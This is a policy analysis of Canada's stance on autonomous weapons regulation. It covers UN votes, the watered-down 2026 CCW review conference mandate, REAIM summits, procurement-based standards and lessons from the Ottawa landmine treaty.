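Campaigners cite several totals to show that most countries want rules on autonomous weapons. The totals measure different things, and it is hard to tell which ones include Canada.

| States | What they did | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| 166, December 2024 | Voted for General Assembly resolution 79/62 | Vote not confirmed; not one of the three opponents |
| 42, September 2025 | Joined Brazil's statement that the rolling text was a sufficient basis for negotiations | No record found of Canada joining |
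| 76, by September 2026 | Supported negotiations based on the text, alone or in a group | No record found of Canada's inclusion |
| 163, 29 October 2026 | Voted in the disarmament committee for the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" | Not one of the five opponents; a yes vote is not confirmed |
| 98, November 2026 | Supported a binding instrument at the review conference | No record found of Canada's inclusion |

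The figure of 98 comes from Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The news agency EFE also reported it in ABC Color's *Casi un centenar de países muestran su apoyo a un tratado* (2026), attributing it to observers of the talks. Automated Decision Research counts 130 states that have expressed general support for a binding instrument at some point since it began monitoring.

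In July 2026 Martin was still describing Canada's position as neutral and urging Canada to support negotiations on the rolling text, so it had probably not joined Brazil's statement by then. It could have joined later, since Brazil presented an updated statement in early September with 47 supporters, four of whom had not previously backed negotiations on the text.

Canada's vote on the October 2026 resolution is not known. The United States and Israel voted no, joining Belarus, North Korea and Russia, which had also opposed the 2024 resolution. A Canadian yes would therefore have been a small public break with the United States. It would not have committed Canada to a treaty, because the resolution called for "an instrument" and governments disagree about whether that instrument should be binding.

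Canada was not among the seven states that formally proposed treaty negotiations before the review conference. For an institute asking Canada to lead, this matters more than any of the votes, because leading would have required Canada to put its name on a proposal.

### The Seventh Review Conference

The seven sponsors were Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. They wanted an expert group to negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol that year. The protocol would have become the CCW's sixth, and its first since 2003.

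On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, released a slower version, with 15 days of negotiation in 2027 and another 15 in 2028. It gave reluctant governments an extra year but kept what the sponsors cared about most, a negotiation and a resulting protocol.

At the September preparatory meeting, Russia's delegate said the expert group should remain a forum for discussion and that Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. Russia agreed that human control was important but wanted each state to decide what form it should take. Austria replied, in effect, that another mandate for discussion would solve nothing.

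The conference opened on Monday 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda. A procedural fight was not a complete surprise, because in September Russia had insisted that observers such as campaign groups avoid "politicized" accusations against states and had said its agreement to the rules applied only to that meeting, according to another United Nations transcript. BNN Bloomberg's *Global leaders struggle on whether to regulate ‘killer robots’ at UN conference* (2026) carried an AFP report that Friday that Russia in particular had slowed the talks and time was running out.

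A clear majority supported Schialer's proposal early in the week, and a dozen states wanted the shorter deadline. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) gives the most detailed account of what happened next. Løvold writes for a newsletter owned by Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and much of the bargaining took place in private, so the account is more reliable on the sequence of drafts than on anyone's motives.

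| When | Wording under discussion | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; "protocol" or "instrument or instruments" | All the operative terms were in dispute |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" to specify and codify existing law | New rules would follow only "where appropriate" |
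| Friday night | "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" | The protocol had gone |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | The text no longer mentioned binding elements |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | "Negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had gone |

The majority first gave up the protocol, then also failed to keep the word "negotiate." Delegates said in the hallways that the Russian team had no instructions from Moscow to accept "negotiations" of any kind. If so, the majority was making concessions to people who were not authorized to accept them.

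"Negotiate" implies that governments are meeting to conclude an agreement, while "elaborate" may mean only that they are working on a document. Losing "prohibitions and restrictions" could do more practical damage, because a state can now argue that a list of banned weapons falls outside the group's task. The pro-treaty states can reasonably reply that the convention's full name includes "Prohibitions or Restrictions".

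### What the new mandate permits

States now have until 2028 to produce an instrument. The agreed phrase does not rule out prohibitions, and a later CCW meeting could adopt the instrument as a binding protocol. States could also end up with voluntary guidelines, or with nothing, because a single government can stop the work at any stage.

This mandate is a little better than the one it replaced, because the group must now write the instrument itself rather than formulate "elements of an instrument". *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report in BNN Bloomberg, reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" while conceding that the glass might be half full or half empty. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". The campaigners have the stronger case, because governments postponed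 the main dispute before the conference, which was about whether the rules should be binding.

Løvold's account of the final days does not mention Canada, and no record has been found of what Canada said at the conference. The closed sessions may partly explain this. Project Ploughshares does not appear to have published its own response by early December.

Canadian leadership probably would not have changed the result. Ninety-eight states had asked for a binding instrument and Russia still refused to accept one verb, so a ninety-ninth would not have changed its position. Canada might have had more influence on the United States, but that country had voted against negotiations three weeks earlier, and there is no sign that Canada could have persuaded it to change course.

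The institute's request makes more sense as advice for the next two years. Canada has said that it wants meaningful human control "where it is required". In the new talks, it could propose where human control is required, which weapons this applies to, and what means of stopping an attack there must be. It could also say whether it wants these requirements to be legally binding. Other governments could then accept or reject a Canadian text, and Parliament could question the minister about it.

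## Working with other middle powers outside the consensus rule

Russia can block any text that Canada proposes in the new Geneva talks, because the consensus rule still applies. Marijan addressed this problem in her summer 2026 article for Project Ploughshares, published a few months before the review conference. She recommends that middle powers stay in UN forums, partly so that the major powers don't shape the rules by themselves, while also forming smaller coalitions that opposing governments can decline to join but can't block.

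Marijan says these coalitions could align their procurement standards, meaning what a government requires before it buys. They could also coordinate on accountability across a weapon's life, so that someone is responsible for a bad design or a faulty update as well as for a bad strike. And they could agree on operational expectations, which might include how much time a reviewer gets per target.

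She does not say which countries would join. She concedes that "middle power" is an imprecise label covering Brazil, Canada, South Korea, Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates, and asks what these states have in common.

### Rules through procurement

Procurement is the most developed of the three ideas, mostly through other researchers' work. In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) identify two points at which a buyer has power over a supplier. The first is before inviting bids, when a defence ministry writes requirements that it can test and put in a contract. The second is the contract itself, which sets out what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who is accountable for which failures. Goussac and Boulanin want governments to publish their expectations, including acceptable error rates, documentation and testing protocols, so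 that companies can design for them from the start.

It helps for countries to set these requirements jointly. Suppose a company would have to spend $6 million to add event logs to its targeting software and run the required tests. If only Canada asks, Canada pays the $6 million or the company declines to bid. If five countries ask for the same logs and tests, each pays $1.2 million. If they ask for five different sets, most of the saving disappears. The company may also find it simpler to leave the logs in for customers who didn't ask for them, so a purchasing rule can spread without a treaty.

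Umi Ariga, writing for the Japanese think tank JIIA, proposes barring companies that fail such standards from selling to any member of the group. Canada already belongs to one large group of buyers. It is the first non-EU country to join SAFE, the European Union's defence-buying scheme, according to RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*. Marijan doesn't mention SAFE, but a shared AI standard would have more effect there than in Canadian contracts alone.

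A purchasing standard fails if a much larger customer wants something else. Marijan reports that the Pentagon office overseeing drone warfare expected its budget to rise from $226 million to $54 billion in 2027. According to Ariga, the Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy directs the department to field leading AI models within 30 days of their public release. A supplier can't meet that deadline and also complete three months of testing for Canada and its partners, so it could make two versions or ignore the smaller buyers. The standard also would not constrain Russian or Chinese weapons that Canada's partners would never buy.

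Canada's defence department has at least helped to promote the procurement idea. It helped to fund Goussac and Boulanin's report, and on 3 March 2026 it co-hosted a 50-minute briefing on the report for people attending the autonomous weapons talks. The invitation from SIPRI, the institute that published the report, lists Major Paul Owens, a defence policy officer for emerging technologies, as giving the introductory remarks. Co-hosting a briefing doesn't commit the department to the recommendations. The obvious next step would be for Canada to publish its own expectations of suppliers.

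### The REAIM summits

Marijan suggests REAIM, a series of summits on military AI started by the Netherlands and South Korea, as one possible forum for the second track. The summits have produced three voluntary texts, and Canada has supported all of them.

| Summit | States endorsing | United States | China | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | 57 to about 60 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
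| Seoul, September 2024 | 61 | Yes | No | Yes |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 at the summit, 45 later | No | No | Yes |

The lower figure for The Hague comes from GCSP's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023), and the Seoul count comes from the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit* (2024). The Department of National Defence's *Minister of National Defence Remarks* (2024) confirm that Canada backed both texts. For A Coruña, most commentators cite the 35 states that endorsed the document at the summit, out of 85 attending. The list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45 states, including Canada, but it is undated, so it doesn't show whether Canada was among the first 35.

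The drop in support is therefore smaller than it first looked, though still large. Only two of Marijan's five examples of middle powers, Canada and South Korea, are on the Spanish list, so her doubts about what holds the group together seem justified.

The REAIM texts have become more practical. Participants at REAIM (2023) in The Hague mostly recognized problems and invited states to write national frameworks. The REAIM (2026) text covers much of what a Canadian policy would need: testing requirements in procurement, approved uses for each system, audit trails, incident reporting, and a senior official responsible for coordination. It also covers decision-support systems.

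The text Canada endorsed in Spain is weakly worded. States are to "promote" testing and "consider" risk assessments, so a ministry could comply by considering an assessment and deciding not to do one. Still, Project Ploughshares can now ask Ottawa when it will carry out these measures at home.

Canada's contribution to REAIM is hard to find beyond these endorsements. Canada has not hosted a summit. The programme for REAIM (2026) reserved places on a panel about regional consultations for French, Spanish, South Korean and Dutch representatives, but not for a Canadian. This is weak evidence, since the programme doesn't list a country for most speakers.

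Canada did more under the Political Declaration, the voluntary American text on military AI. In March 2024, delegates from 60 countries met near Washington and formed three working groups, according to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024). Canada and Portugal co-led the group on accountability. It was to work out what three of the declaration's principles require in practice: that personnel take "appropriate care", that they can audit how a system was built, and that anyone who uses or approves it has enough training to resist automation bias.

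This is close to what Marijan asks of a Canadian policy, and the defence department helped fund research to support it. West (2024) concluded in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* that existing law could keep commanders accountable, provided they had predictable systems, training and discipline. But the working group depended on sponsorship that the United States no longer seems willing to give. Horowitz and Kahn suggest in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that REAIM take over some of the declaration's work helping states build capacity. Canada and Portugal both endorsed REAIM's A Coruña text, so they could move the accountability group there. That would give Canada a specific job in a forum where it has mostly been a signatory.

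### The Dutch model

Marijan was more impressed by the Netherlands. In A Coruña, Dutch academics and officials presented an approach to governing defence AI in which defence authorities work with universities, companies and civil society. Defence ministries have always talked to contractors, but she notes that non-governmental organizations seldom have an active role. One participant attributed the Dutch approach to a culture of adaptation and a tolerance for "managed risk".

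Some panelists at the summit worried about creeping militarization and about defence priorities narrowing what scholars study. The same worry applies to Project Ploughshares, which receives defence department funding. A Canadian version would need to let outside groups see test results and publish their objections. Otherwise the department could cite their attendance as evidence of scrutiny without having changed anything.

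### The landmine treaty

Canada has worked outside the CCW before. In May 1996, CCW members tightened restrictions on anti-personnel mines but did not ban the weapons. That October, at a conference in Ottawa, Foreign Minister Lloyd Axworthy surprised other governments by inviting them back to sign a ban by the end of 1997. Austria drafted a text, and the final negotiations took place in Oslo under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, failed to get them and did not sign. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa.

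The treaty achieved a good deal without the major powers. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and recorded casualties worldwide fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013 before rising again. The effect on countries outside it is less clear. The United States had largely stopped using these mines before the treaty existed, and in 2024 it agreed to send some to Ukraine. Russia has laid huge numbers of them there, and several of Russia's neighbours have since left the treaty.

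In 2014, Mines Action Canada and eight other groups called on Canada to lead again, this time against autonomous weapons. Paul Hannon, the head of Mines Action Canada, argued in Global News' *Stop killer war machines* that it would be far better to stop the weapons before anyone deployed them, which is no longer possible.

Autonomous weapons are also harder to define than landmines. The landmine treaty covers a mine "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person", and an inspector can usually tell whether an object fits. A software update can let a drone that needed a pilot's approval for each target choose its own, without changing how it looks. A missing antenna gave investigators in Zaporizhzhia a clue, but an antenna on one of the Operation Spiderweb drones would have shown very little about whether a pilot was approving its targets.

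Members of the landmine treaty can count and destroy their stockpiles, but nobody can confirm that a government has deleted every copy of a program. An agreement on autonomous weapons would have to rely more on records of what each weapon did and who authorized it. This supports Marijan's second track, because purchasing standards that require audit trails would create those records. The records would be evidence only about countries that agreed to keep and share them.

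Project Ploughshares has come close to demanding a treaty outside the CCW, most clearly in Kianna Low-A-Chee's 2025 article on the earlier treaties. Its UN submission that year called for "concrete, enforceable frameworks" but did not say where they should be negotiated. Marijan's 2026 article mentions neither landmines nor a separate treaty. The coalitions she describes would produce common standards, a much smaller undertaking than the landmine treaty process Axworthy started.

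### Rules without the major powers

Any such coalition faces the objection that the armed forces most likely to use these weapons will be outside it. Horowitz and Kahn warn that diplomacy on military AI could lose touch with what armed forces do, but they still want middle powers to continue without the United States and China. REAIM could help the many governments that are adopting AI with few policies or none. Hiebert thinks middle powers should write a code of conduct and preserve it until the military powers see its value. That may happen after a bad enough accident, but middle powers can't rely on it.

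Ariga's more ambitious reply is that American military AI depends on allies for chips, equipment and minerals, so those allies could attach conditions to their cooperation. The argument is strongest for the Netherlands, which dominates advanced chipmaking equipment, and for South Korea and Japan. Ariga doesn't mention Canada, which seems unlikely to threaten to withhold supplies from the United States over testing standards. The more modest claim that a coalition's rules would at least govern its own members' forces is easier to defend, since those forces also buy targeting software and can kill the wrong people.

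Canada's dependence on American systems makes even that difficult. Ariga notes that allies who build around American platforms also take on American update schedules and testing standards, much as F-35 buyers rely on software that Washington controls. They can end up fielding systems that never went through the safeguards they endorse in public. Canada's government called common standards among allies "crucial" in its 2025 UN submission, but that doesn't settle whose standards they would be. In her CIGI article on the national AI strategy, Marijan warns that countries pursuing technological sovereignty may lose the ability to operate together.

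A coalition of buyers could ask for a contractual right to test each American update before installing it, and would have a better chance of getting that right than Canada alone. If Washington refused, Canada would have to choose between the equipment and its own rule, and Marijan's article gives no guidance on which should take priority.

### Whether voluntary standards replace a ban

Campaigners have some reason to suspect that voluntary standards are a substitute for a treaty. West describes the Political Declaration as an effort to move discussion away from whether to ban autonomous weapons and toward best practice. Blanchard reports in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that some policymakers think modest measures prevent stronger ones, while others see them as a foundation for later law.

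The record so far gives more support to the second group. Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Panama endorsed the A Coruña text and then sponsored the proposal for treaty negotiations in the same year, so endorsing voluntary standards didn't stop them from seeking a treaty. Canada is a more worrying case because it has backed every REAIM text and helped lead work under the American declaration, but did not join those sponsors. A government that wants to look active without committing itself could behave this way, although Canada's caution about the treaty predates REAIM.

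The two-track strategy therefore adds something for decision-support systems, because the treaty under discussion would leave them out and shared standards are the closest thing to international rules that anyone is proposing. For autonomous weapons, the strategy looks more like a retreat from 2020, when the institute wanted Canada to help ban them. The UN track in Marijan's 2026 article keeps a binding agreement possible, but without mention of a ban, and none of the measures she lists for the coalitions would prohibit a weapon.

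The coalitions could close part of that gap by agreeing on what they will refuse to buy. If Canada, the Netherlands and a dozen others refused to buy any weapon that selects and attacks people without a further human decision, they would have a small ban among themselves that Russia could not block. A later government could drop this policy more easily than a treaty. But Canada could adopt it before the Geneva talks end in 2028 and then propose it there as a rule it already follows.
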